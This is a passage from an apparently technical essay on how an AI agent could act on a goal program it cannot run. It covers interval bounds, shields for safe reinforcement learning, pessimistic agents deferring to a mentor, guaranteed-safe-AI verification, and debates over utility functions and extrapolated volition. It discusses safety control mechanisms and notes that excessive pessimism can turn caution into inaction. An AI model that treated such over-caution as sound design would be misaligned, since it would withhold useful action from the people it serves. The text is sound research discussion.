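This rule also favours B, but the two rules can disagree. Suppose the agent must choose between A and a new action D, which scores between 49 and 100. The cautious rule favours A, because 50 is more than 49. Minimax regret favours D, because D could fall short of A by at most 1 point, while A could fall short of D by 50. Most people would probably choose D, but someone for whom a score below 50 meant disaster would choose A.

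If the probabilities in the expected-value calculation are right, choosing B lowers the agent's score by 5 points on average, since it expects 75 from B and 80 from C. If the probability that C scores 95 should have been 0.5 instead of 0.8, C's expected score is only 57.5, and choosing B raises the agent's score by 17.5 points on average. The case for guaranteed bounds is strongest when the agent has little reason to trust its probabilities, and an agent that will never see a score has less reason to trust them than most agents do.

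### Comparing two actions directly

Bounding each action's score separately can hide an easy comparison between them. Suppose one action scores w and another scores w − 5, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 100. The first action is better by 5 points whatever w is. But its interval is [0, 100] and the other's is [−5, 95], so an agent that looked only at the intervals would conclude that the first action might be worse by as much as 95 points.

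The cautious rule can even lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the analysis happens to find a tighter bound for the second action, between 20 and 90, while its bound for the first is still between 0 and 100. The agent compares the lower bounds, 20 and 0, and takes the second action, even though it is certainly worse.

The remedy is to analyse both actions together, using the octagon domain to track the difference between their scores. Suppose a variant of B, called B′, starts at 55 instead of 60, and the loop's test gives the same result for both on every pass. The gap starts at 5, and when the test selects the branch that adds 1, both scores rise together until B reaches the clamp at 100. B′ can then reach the same score but can't exceed it. The gap therefore stays between 0 and 5, so B is never worse than B′, even though their intervals, [60, 100] and [55, 100], overlap.

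Comparisons of this kind may need no bounds on the output. Suppose an agent can choose one of two contracts that pay only if the number of primes below 10^100 is even. The first pays 10 pounds and the second pays 12. The agent should take the second, and it can be sure of this without any information about whether the number is even.

When a goal program contains a person, direct comparison can skip the person's reflection only if that reflection is the same whichever action the agent takes. Most of the simulation might be the same, but the person's conclusions could still depend on the action. In the example of B and B′, a single day on which the test gave different results could add a point to B′ and not to B, and after enough such days B′ would be ahead. Direct comparison therefore works best for actions that differ only in some simple way, such as how much they cost.

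### False alarms and missed harms

An agent that relies on a sound test has to accept false alarms. Suppose it is considering 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful. A sound test for harm flags all 10. If the test's over-approximation is loose, it might also flag 30 per cent of the 990 harmless plans, which is 297, so only about 3 per cent of the 307 flagged plans would be harmful.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against a plan, since it raises the probability of harm from 1 per cent to about 3. The 693 unflagged plans are all guaranteed to be harmless, so the agent can choose whichever of them it likes best. It loses little by discarding the other 307 if good plans are plentiful, but it could lose a great deal if the best plans are complicated, because complicated plans are harder to analyse and so more likely to be flagged.

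The agent can recover some of these plans with a second sound test that is slower but more precise. Passing any one sound test is enough to show that a plan is harmless, so the agent can safely accept a plan that fails the first test but passes the second. If the second test flags 30 per cent of the 297 false alarms, about 89 remain, and harmful plans make up about a tenth of those still flagged.

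An unsound test might raise far fewer false alarms and miss only 1 per cent of the harmful plans. Suppose 1 per cent of a million plans are harmful. The test lets through 100 of these 10,000 harmful plans. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless plans, about 980,000 plans pass, and roughly one in 9,800 of them is harmful. This may be good enough for an agent that carries out one plan picked at random, but an agent that carries out 10,000 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one harmful plan. With a sound test, the chance is zero however many plans the agent carries out, whether the harm is a crashed aircraft or a suffering person inside a simulation.

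### Intervals in place of probabilities

Researchers who study planning have built agents that act on bounds. They usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent picks an action in each state and fixed probabilities determine the next state and the reward. People seldom know these probabilities exactly. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) uses a version that gives only an interval for each probability, and the same three researchers published a fuller theory of these bounded-parameter MDPs in 2000. Since the probabilities could lie anywhere in their intervals, each state has a range of possible values instead of a single one.

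To find the window, the algorithm calculates each action's value under the worst and best probabilities that the bounds allow. Suppose that an action leads either to a good state worth 100 or to a bad one worth 20, and that the probability of the good state is between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst case is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. The best case is 0.9, which gives 92, so the action's value lies between 60 and 92. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every state, using the latest bounds on the states that follow, until the bounds settle. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which describes software for such problems, similarly models the probabilities as chosen by an adversary playing against the strategy.

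Recent versions start with the widest possible bounds and tighten them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the probability of winning. It initially assigns 1 to states from which the agent is sure to win, 0 to states from which it is sure to lose, and the interval [0, 1] to all others. Tightening can be slow. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a guaranteed rate for Markov chains, in which the agent has no choices. If the farthest state is k steps from a state where the outcome is decided, and the smallest probability of any step is δ, then every k rounds multiply the width of the bounds by at most 1 − δ^k. With k = 10 and δ = 0.1, this rate guarantees only that the width halves within about 70 billion rounds.

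Interval probabilities would give C a narrower range than [0, 100]. The earlier estimates of 95 and 20 for C came from approval rates of about 55 and 49 per cent. If the agent knows only that the chance of approval on any given day lies between these rates, then C's expected score lies between about 20 and 95. But this range bounds only the expected score, not the actual score, and it depends on treating the simulated days as a series of chance events, which a sound analysis of the program would not assume. The cautious rule still favours B, which has a minimum of 60.

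### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so it may do damage before it learns what to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a separate program, called a shield, that blocks unsafe actions. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe.

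One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The designers don't know how the energy use depends on the water level, but the shield needs only the limits on the flow.

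Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment may do anything that these limits allow. The tank's game has 602 states. The shield blocks an action if the environment could then force an overflow or an empty tank, however well the agent played afterwards. For example, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. This would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, just below the limit.

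The shield uses an over-approximation of what the environment can do, and it blocks no more actions than that over-approximation requires. In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every setting and learned faster in most. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield left the score unchanged and prevented every violation of two rules about when the submarine should surface.

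The researchers got these results in settings where they could describe the dangers precisely. In the two grid worlds, for example, the shield had an exact model of the environment. A shield based on looser bounds blocks more. If it required a guaranteed score of at least 55, it would allow only B, and at 65 it would allow nothing.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that shields are still rarely used. They say the main obstacle is the lack of accessible software connecting the tools for building shields with the usual tools for reinforcement learning. Building the model also takes a lot of work and expertise. Their software calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold,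 such as 5 per cent. If every action is above the threshold, it allows the least risky one. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the guarantee that the threshold was meant to provide no longer holds in that state.

Other researchers have tried to do without a model written in advance. In *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the shield learns to predict the cost of actions. The agent is then safe only on average, and the limit on its expected cost depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.

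Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much reward an agent loses under a stronger safety guarantee. They sampled an environment with unknown probabilities, calculated an interval for each, and built a shield safe for every combination of probabilities within the intervals. With few samples, the intervals were wide and the agent earned less reward than it could have. In one version of the game *Pac-Man*, they were so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. As the number of samples grew, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities.

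They compared this with a shield that treated the best estimate of each probability as exact. Agents with that shield often earned a high reward even with few samples, but frequently broke the safety requirement. This is the choice between C and B on a small scale. An agent that acts on its best estimates tends to score well but has no protection when those estimates are wrong.

The intervals in this experiment narrow because the researchers can take more samples, but sampling can't prove that a transition never happens. If a transition hasn't occurred in 1,000 samples, the 95 per cent interval for its probability still extends to about 0.4 per cent. An agent whose goal program is never run can't take even one sample of a full run, so it needs a better analysis to narrow the interval for C.

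### Pessimistic agents

A shield needs a description of what to avoid. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked how an agent could avoid disasters that its designers hadn't thought of. Their agent has a large collection of hypotheses about how the world works, and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. It keeps only the most probable hypotheses, enough to account for a fraction β of the total probability. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever remaining hypothesis is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest score.

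The fraction β determines how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose the agent again assigns probability 0.8 to C scoring 95 and 0.2 to C scoring 20. If β is 0.7, it can ignore the possibility that C scores 20, so it picks C. If β is 0.95, it has to consider that possibility. C is then worth 20 in the worst case and B is worth 60, so the agent picks B.

Pessimism would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, perhaps a human, who can act on its behalf. The agent defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much better it thinks the mentor might do. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

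The main safety result covers any event E that has never happened and belongs to a broad class of events that a computer could recognise. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, even if its designers never described E or thought of it. The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Before E, the agent cannot observe any difference between the two worlds. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the hypothetical world among its hypotheses, and any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent then prefers another plan or lets the mentor decide.

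The result applies equally to good events that have never happened, which is one way caution can turn into inaction. The agent also requires far more computation than any real machine could do, except with very simple collections of hypotheses, and the true description of the world has to be among those hypotheses. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

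The guarantee is also probabilistic. The chance that the agent causes E is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the probability the agent initially assigned to the true world and c is the imagined world's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β must be 0.9999 for this limit to be 10 per cent. An interval analysis of B doesn't require values for β, c or w.

The pessimistic agent receives a reward after every step, so it can discard hypotheses that predicted the wrong reward. An agent with a goal program can't do this, because nobody runs the program and it never sees a score. The agent can discard a hypothesis about C's score only by proving something about the program.

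### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed applying this way of thinking to advanced AI in general. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

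The definition requires a world model that covers every relevant effect and, where feasible, is "conservatively overapproximated". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest overapproximating human behaviour too, because an accurate model of a person would be as complex as an advanced AI system and just as hard to understand. The world model can instead list things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. The analysis of B and C treats the simulated person's day in the same way.

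They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep trying to do better. "Score at least 55" meets this condition, but "score as high as possible" may not. An agent that followed this advice would use its goal program as a pass-or-fail test for actions and stop searching once it found one that passed.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs against a specification.

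In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then led the Safeguarded AI programme, explained that it had dropped a plan to train specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than he had expected. *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the programme's aims by its current director, Nora Ammann, redirects the £18 million involved to mathematical and software tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

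Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness. Engineers can write down a firewall's specification and check it. A program that models a person's reflection is much further away and isn't among the programme's current targets.

### Guarantees about the program as written

The main objection to relying on guaranteed bounds is that a sound analysis's guarantee applies to a program or a model, which may not match the world or what its author meant. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102. Alshiekh and colleagues designed the game so that the shield wins whenever the environment breaks the assumed limits, so the shield has to work only in environments that stay within them.

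A goal program can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the programmer who wrote B's loop meant to add a point whenever the simulated person approves, but swapped the two branches, so the program adds a point whenever the person disapproves. The analysis would still be sound and the interval would still be [60, 100], so an agent following the cautious rule would still choose B, even though the score would now be higher the more the person disapproved.

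Small errors in a world model can also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that is provably safe for n steps according to a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. In the real world, the plan is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, a million-step plan is guaranteed only about a 37 per cent probability of being safe, even though the proof is correct.

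They reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Finally, they point out that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

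The reply about open assumptions works well for the water tank. Once somebody has written down that at most 2 litres flow in per second, an engineer can measure the flow to check this. Ammann wants tools that help people do this on a larger scale, including monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. She expects that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

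This approach works less well for a goal program like Christiano's. People can correct some mistakes by comparing the modelled brain with a real one, but they can't measure whether centuries of reflection in an artificial environment would lead to conclusions worth acting on. Stating that assumption openly helps only if someone can judge it.

This difficulty comes from letting a program define the goal and isn't specific to guaranteed bounds. Agents that act on proofs or on expected scores also reason about the program as written, so they too would choose B's faulty loop. A guarantee may make the problem worse in practice if people mistake a proof about the program for a proof about the goal they had in mind.

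## Whether value should be defined by a program at all

An agent with a goal program has to act on a number it can't compute, because its designers defined value as the program's output. Proofs, probabilities and guaranteed bounds are ways to act without computing that number, but some researchers think it was a mistake to define value this way.

### Utility as a function of complete worlds

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a common view of rational preference that he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent has beliefs about worlds, which are complete physical descriptions of a universe. Its preferences are a computable function U that assigns a number to each world. "Computable" means that some program F can take a margin of error ε and a world, written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, and print a number within ε of U's value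 for that world after a finite time.

Defining U by a program demands a lot, though it is tempting because an agent that maximises U presumably has to calculate it. If a person cares about beauty, calculating their U requires identifying beauty from a list of particle positions. And since F stops after reading finitely many digits, the digits it hasn't read can't change U by more than 2ε.

For some simple preferences, no program can compute the value of every world. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it presses a button on any day, however late, and −10 if it never does. Each world can be written as a string such as 0001000..., where the 1 marks the day of the press. A program that searches the string for a 1 returns 10 when it finds one, but if the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever and never returns −10.

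No program F can compute U, although U takes only one sentence to state. Given the all-zero string and a margin of 1, F has to stop and print a number between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,001, F reads the same 1,000 zeros and prints the same number, but the true utility is 10.

Defenders of reductive utility can welcome this result. The button comes from the procrastination paradox, in which waiting one more day never does any harm but waiting forever does. If only computable preferences count as rational, the puzzle can't arise. Demski would rather not exclude uncomputable preferences, because people may have them.

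One commenter proposed describing the world with just two possibilities, "pressed" and "never pressed", which makes U trivial to compute. Demski answered that an agent observes single days, not all of eternity. He also considered adding a digit to the front of the string to record whether a press ever happens, so that U depends only on that digit. But this format allows a string whose first digit means "pressed" and whose other digits are all 0, which describes no possible world.

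A goal program that sets no limit on the simulated person's reflection could, like the search for the 1, fail to return a score in the worst case, when an agent most needs one.

### Values for propositions

Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In this framework, an agent assigns a probability P and a value U directly to propositions, such as "I take action C". The value of a proposition is how good the agent expects things to be if the proposition is true. The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't need complete worlds, since it can always add more detail to a proposition.

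The values have to obey an averaging rule. For any propositions E and A,

U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Let E be "the agent takes C" and let A be "the simulated person approves more often than they disapprove". Suppose that before deciding, the agent gives "E and A" a probability of 0.4 and a value of 95, and gives "E and not A" a probability of 0.1 and a value of 20. Then P(E) is 0.5, and

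U(E) = (95 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 80.

The ordinary expected-value calculation also gave 80 for C, but the ordinary theory starts from the utility of each world and derives everything else. Here the agent can start from the value of any proposition. If it is confident that C is worth 80 and that C with approval is worth 95, it can infer that C without approval is worth 20. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

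An agent of this kind can deal with the button by updating a probability. In Demski's example, pressing the button on any day has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button and 2^−(t+1) to pressing it on day t (1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second). Its expected utility is therefore 10 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = 0. After n days without a press, the probability of a later press is 1/(2^n + 1). This is 1/3 after one day and 1/1,025 after ten, so the expected utility falls towards −10. Pressing the button today guarantees a utility of 10, so the agent presses it at once.

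Demski acknowledges that this doesn't resolve the procrastination paradox. If waiting brings some benefit, an agent could wait forever while always expecting to press the button one day. He would require its expectations to meet the standard of logical induction, but that standard doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether a process ever stops. Instead, he wants people to be able to correct the agent. He counts the waiting as a mistake if a person, or "some extrapolated human volition", would look at the agent and tell it to press the button now. So Demski still relies on something like the idealised judgement that Christiano's specification was meant to define.

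Another commenter doubted that agents need to evaluate U at all. A general can't calculate the chance of winning a war from everything he knows, but he can tell that some actions make victory more likely. Demski replied that the Go-playing program AlphaGo also relies on such quick judgements, but it learns them from feedback. That feedback requires something that can compute the true result at some point. An agent whose goal program is never run has no such feedback.

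### Kosoy's defence of utility functions

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Demski in the discussion of his essay and in a later review. She agrees that defining preferences over particles is a bad idea, because the agent would have to rebuild its goals whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at most a hint of a solution. Someone would still have to specify a language for the propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agents behave well. Demski hopes logical induction can provide all this, but Kosoy didn't think he had shown that it can.

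She also thinks a utility function can solve the problem if it takes a description in everyday terms as input. If she cares about people, her utility function includes a model of what a person is. The agent then learns physics as a more detailed account of how people and other things behave. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the utility function but has the agent calculate expected values using sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. She acknowledged that this theory also has drawbacks.

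Demski doubted that any fixed description could capture what people value. A classical economist sees individuals each pursuing their own satisfaction, while a hippie sees good and bad energy and people on the same wavelength. Reconciling the values in these two views would take philosophical work, which might never produce a final list of things for U to depend on. Kosoy replied that this confuses what an ideal agent can value with what humans value. She would treat human preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change.

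The button example didn't persuade her either. She would rather understand computable utility functions thoroughly before generalising, and she pointed out that preferences like these may leave the agent with no best plan. For example, pressing the button on day t might be worth 10 − 1/t and never pressing it −10. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next day is slightly better, but never pressing it is worst of all. Demski would accept an agent whose losses stay within some limit.

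Kosoy then gave an example in which even the expected utility is uncomputable. Suppose that at the beginning of time, someone writes a random program by flipping coins. On day n, the button is pressed if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate this by flipping the coins, running the program and writing down a digit for each day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy.

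To see why, suppose a program of k digits has probability 2^−k, and somebody knows the first n binary digits of the constant. They could run all programs side by side, adding 2^−k to a total whenever a program of k digits halted, until the total reached the number formed by those n digits. Any program of n digits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−n and push the total above the constant. So someone who could compute the constant could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

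If p is Chaitin's constant, the agent's expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which the agent can't compute because p is uncomputable. Running programs for longer gives better lower bounds on p, but no general method can determine how close those bounds are to p. Demski's example worked because he chose probabilities that are easy to sum.

Demski's approach can avoid this problem. Standard probability theory requires the probability of a press on some day to equal the infinite sum of the probabilities for each day. He drops this requirement because an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs. The agent can then use any probability of a press that fits what it has worked out so far. It always has a probability to act on, but that probability may be badly wrong, as with the 0.8 probability that C scores 95.

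Demski and Kosoy still disagree about whether any preference worth having is uncomputable, and about how often an agent can compute the values of propositions when it can't compute U. Demski later conceded that his essay shows only that reductive utility has a plausible alternative. He noted that an ordinary utility function with ordinary probabilities is easy to convert into the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. He had heard that the reverse conversion is possible only by methods that don't construct the function, but he hadn't found a proof. He therefore believes that his framework covers more computable agents, but he hasn't shown this in detail.

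A third participant objected that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework starts with fixed probabilities and changes them only when the agent learns that something has happened. People also change their minds just by thinking. This matters for a goal program, because thinking is the main way to learn about its output. Demski's version uses logical induction, which allows for changes of this kind, and that is a good reason to prefer it to the original framework.

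An agent that values propositions could still use a goal program. "The program would return 95 for C" is a proposition, so the agent can give it a probability and a value. The agent could then treat the program's output as one consideration among others, and give it less weight if it found a mistake in the program, such as the swapped branches in B's loop.

### Deliberation that may never settle

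If a goal program contains a person, it is hard to justify giving that person 300 years of thought instead of 301. The designers could instead define the goal as the answer the person approaches as the time grows without limit, but there may be no such answer.

Since 2008, critics of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition have objected that a tiny difference at the start might lead the same person to very different values. A person's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they accept it, and accepting it can affect which arguments convince them later.

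C's loop shows that an answer can fail to settle without causing much trouble. If the simulated person approves six times for every five disapprovals, the score keeps rising and falling and never converges to a limit. But in the long run it is at 80 or above about 98 per cent of the time, so it hardly matters when the program stops. Sensitivity to early events is more serious. Suppose that events in the first year determine whether the person becomes generous or bitter, and that a bitter person disapproves slightly more often than they approve. The score will then average about 95 if the person becomes generous and about 20 if they become bitter, and more thinking time won't bring the two averages closer.

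Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act where the extrapolated conclusions agree and hold back where they don't. Critics reply that the conclusions may agree on very little. Another defender gave up the idea of a single right answer. He imagined a thousand copies of Christiano living together in comfort and discussing what the AI should do, with the AI acting once a large majority supports a plan. Slight changes to this arrangement might lead to very different futures, but he would be happy with one chosen at random. On this view, the agent needs to establish that nearly all the possible outputs are good, which may be easier than finding out which one is real.

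Others would stop the reflection early. One proposal is to ask what somebody twice as intelligent would conclude after thinking for ten times as long with ten times as much information. Its proposer compares reflection to a search for the lowest point in a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows. Moderate reflection leads towards the valley floor, while further thought may only determine which hollow the search ends in. If this guess is right, stopping early would help an agent that can't run its program, because the general direction is easier to predict than the exact endpoint. But nobody has tested the guess on people, and a person who stops early keeps any mistakes that longer thought would have corrected.

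### Reasoning without the rest of the person

A simulated person might also reflect badly. No human has ever spent centuries in an artificial world with unlimited computing power. Christiano himself said that his views about whether hypothetical people matter would change if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation.

June Ku, who developed a rival specification called MetaEthical.AI, objects that simulating a whole person copies their biases along with their reasoning. The simulated people might never overcome their moral blind spots, or the strange surroundings might slowly drive them mad. Ku argues that choosing someone exceptionally good doesn't solve this, because even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are obvious in hindsight.

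*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) therefore proposes extracting the reasoning from the brain and extrapolating only that.

1. Find a decision algorithm whose structure matches the causal processes in the brain. It should compress the brain's behaviour as much as possible and interpret the person charitably.
2. Work out what the person's thoughts refer to. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and more complex thoughts are built from them using logic and causation, as in "the cause of this sensation".
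3. Identify the standards that the person uses to decide what to value and how to make decisions, and follow those standards to their conclusions.
4. Combine the results for different people. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* compares this to choosing a centre of gravity between their utility functions.

Suppose a man believes that everyone's pain matters equally, but ignores the pain of foreigners because his friends do. A simulation of him might keep ignoring their pain for centuries. Ku's method would keep the principle and discard the habit, as long as the principle is one of the standards he relies on when he reflects.

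A critic pointed out that a person's fundamental standards seem to leave most of their actual moral views open, and that their surroundings and the status they seek strongly influence those views. Ku agreed that people's views often depart from what their standards imply, but answered that the method follows only correct reasoning from the standards, so a bias has no effect unless the standards endorse it. This deals with bad reasoning, but not with biased standards. The same critic liked that Christiano's version assumes less about the nature of ethics. Ku's has a theory of ethics built in, and if the theory is wrong, the output may be too. Ku would check the theory against what people mean by "ought", and ideally have the AI correct it.

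A commenter on that summary pointed out a more technical problem with combining people's values. The method ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Knowing that 95 is better than 75 and 75 is better than 20 doesn't settle whether a guaranteed 75 is better than a gamble between 95 and 20. Ku agreed that the method should rank gambles as well. The commenter also noticed that if everyone came to regard two outcomes as the same, the compromise between their other preferences could change. Ku's first version assumes that the right way to divide the world into outcomes is given.

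Nobody could run Ku's program either, since it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. Ku expects a practical AI to make its best guess from ordinary evidence about people. In Ku's view, the full definition describes what the AI is guessing at. The AI would therefore still need a way to act on an output it can't compute.

Christiano later tried to make the people in the definition less strange. In his newer version, the AI predicts the judgements of people in futures it could bring about, in which it protects them while they think. Each person can delegate the decision to someone in a slightly later future. Christiano hoped that an AI would find these people easier to reason about than the ones in his 2012 program. A critic replied that some of the futures might be so unlikely that the AI would know little about them. Christiano also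 saw that people might be reluctant to report that their own future had gone wrong if the AI would then choose a future in which they never existed.

### Doing the philosophy now

Mitchell Porter (2012), in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, argued that living people should work out human values themselves. He had admired Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a research plan in which scientists would find out how people make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards, and build an AI that uses the result. In his view, Christiano had only formalised a way to outsource this work to simulated people. Porter parodied Christiano's proposal as a single line of code with all the difficulty hidden inside two functions, one that creates a model of a researcher and another that runs that model to solve the problem.

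To show what direct work would look like, Porter imagined an AI designed to be friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Its designers would study how the worm makes decisions, work out how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. Humans are far more complicated, but he saw no fundamental reason to use a different method for them. He also thought nonhuman AI would probably exist before anyone could simulate a human brain.

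A defender of Christiano's approach replied that the AI needs only a probable answer, not a simulation. People can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, so a powerful AI should be able to as well. It could even infer a model of a person by looking for the program most likely to have produced a long record the person wrote, though it would need some way to separate the person from the rest of the world. The defender was willing to switch to Porter's approach if it proved more promising, but thought researchers so far had a "viable attack on the meta-problem" and none on the problem itself.

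Porter was right that writing down a definition does not answer the philosophical questions. An AI that has to estimate what centuries of reflection would conclude needs evidence, and some of the best evidence is the reflection people have already done. If philosophers find a convincing argument, the simulated person would probably find it too, so the AI can make a better estimate. Designers who leave the final answer to a simulated person still have a good reason to work on the question themselves.

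## How each approximation biases choice

An agent that will never learn its goal program's output has to act on approximations of it, either guaranteed bounds or best guesses. Each kind of approximation favours a particular type of action, so its errors add up over many choices instead of roughly cancelling out, as purely random errors might.

### Lower bounds

Suppose that running the goal program would give B a score of 70 and C a score of 95. The cautious rule picks the action with the highest guaranteed minimum, so the agent takes B, whose minimum is 60, over C, whose minimum is 0. It ends up with 25 points fewer than C would have given it. C has a low minimum because its score can move both ways on every pass, which makes the score hard to bound but has little to do with how good C is.

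If C would have scored 20, caution would have gained the agent 50 points, so the bias appears only over many choices. If actions like B average 75 points and actions like C average 80, the agent gives up about 500 points over a hundred such choices because it takes the action like B every time.

Widening, which jumps to a looser bound so that the analysis of a loop can finish, adds its own distortion. Suppose a fourth action, D, has a score that starts at 90. One branch of its loop subtracts 1 and raises any result below 85 to 85. The other branch does nothing. D's score therefore lies between 85 and 90, and an interval analysis without widening finds this range in five rounds and confirms it in a sixth. But when the lower bound drops from 90 to 89 in the first round, an analysis that widens to the thresholds 0 and 100 moves it to 0. As with B, narrowing doesn't repair this. The analysis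 reports [0, 90], so the cautious rule chooses B over D. If B would score 70, the agent loses at least 15 points.

An agent that compared the midpoints of the intervals would also undervalue D. It would rank D last because D's midpoint is 45, lower than those of A, B and C, even though D can't score below 85.

The analyser's designers can fix this case by adding 85 to the list of thresholds or by delaying the widening for six rounds, but they have to notice the problem first. They can't tell from the interval [0, 90] alone whether the 0 comes from the program or from the widening.

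Lower bounds can also steer an agent away from what its designers wanted it to care about, the simulated person's judgment. Suppose B isn't available. The guaranteed minimums are then 50 for A, 0 for C and 0 for D, so the agent takes A and loses at least 35 points compared with D. A is easy to analyse because both branches of its loop leave the score unchanged, so the simulated person's approval or disapproval makes no difference. The more an action's score depends on what the person would think, the harder the score is to bound, and the less likely a cautious agent is to choose that action.

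An agent that takes B is still guaranteed to score at least 60, whatever it has missed elsewhere. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), which discusses medical and other safety-critical decisions, describes the extreme case, in which avoiding any action ensures safety but leaves the predictions with no practical use.

### Upper bounds

Upper bounds have the opposite bias. With the thresholds 0 and 100, the upper bounds are 50 for A, 100 for B, 100 for C and 90 for D. An action that nobody has analysed has an upper bound of infinity, so it beats all four.

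Further analysis of an action can only raise its lower bound or reduce its upper bound, as long as the analyser keeps the tighter of its old and new bounds. Studying an action therefore can't make it less attractive to a cautious agent, which chooses by lower bound. An optimistic agent chooses by upper bound, which study can't raise, so it tends to favour the actions that have been studied least.

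Optimism is nevertheless a respectable strategy in reinforcement learning. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Before each round of play, the learner works out which models of the world fit its data, and plans as if the most favourable of them were true. If an action turns out worse than the learner hoped, it learns from the low reward, lowers its upper bound on that action's value, and moves on. An agent whose goal program is never run doesn't receive that feedback, so it can repeat the same mistake forever.

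Upper bounds are still useful for ruling actions out, as when A's maximum of 50 falls short of B's minimum of 60.

### The optimiser's curse

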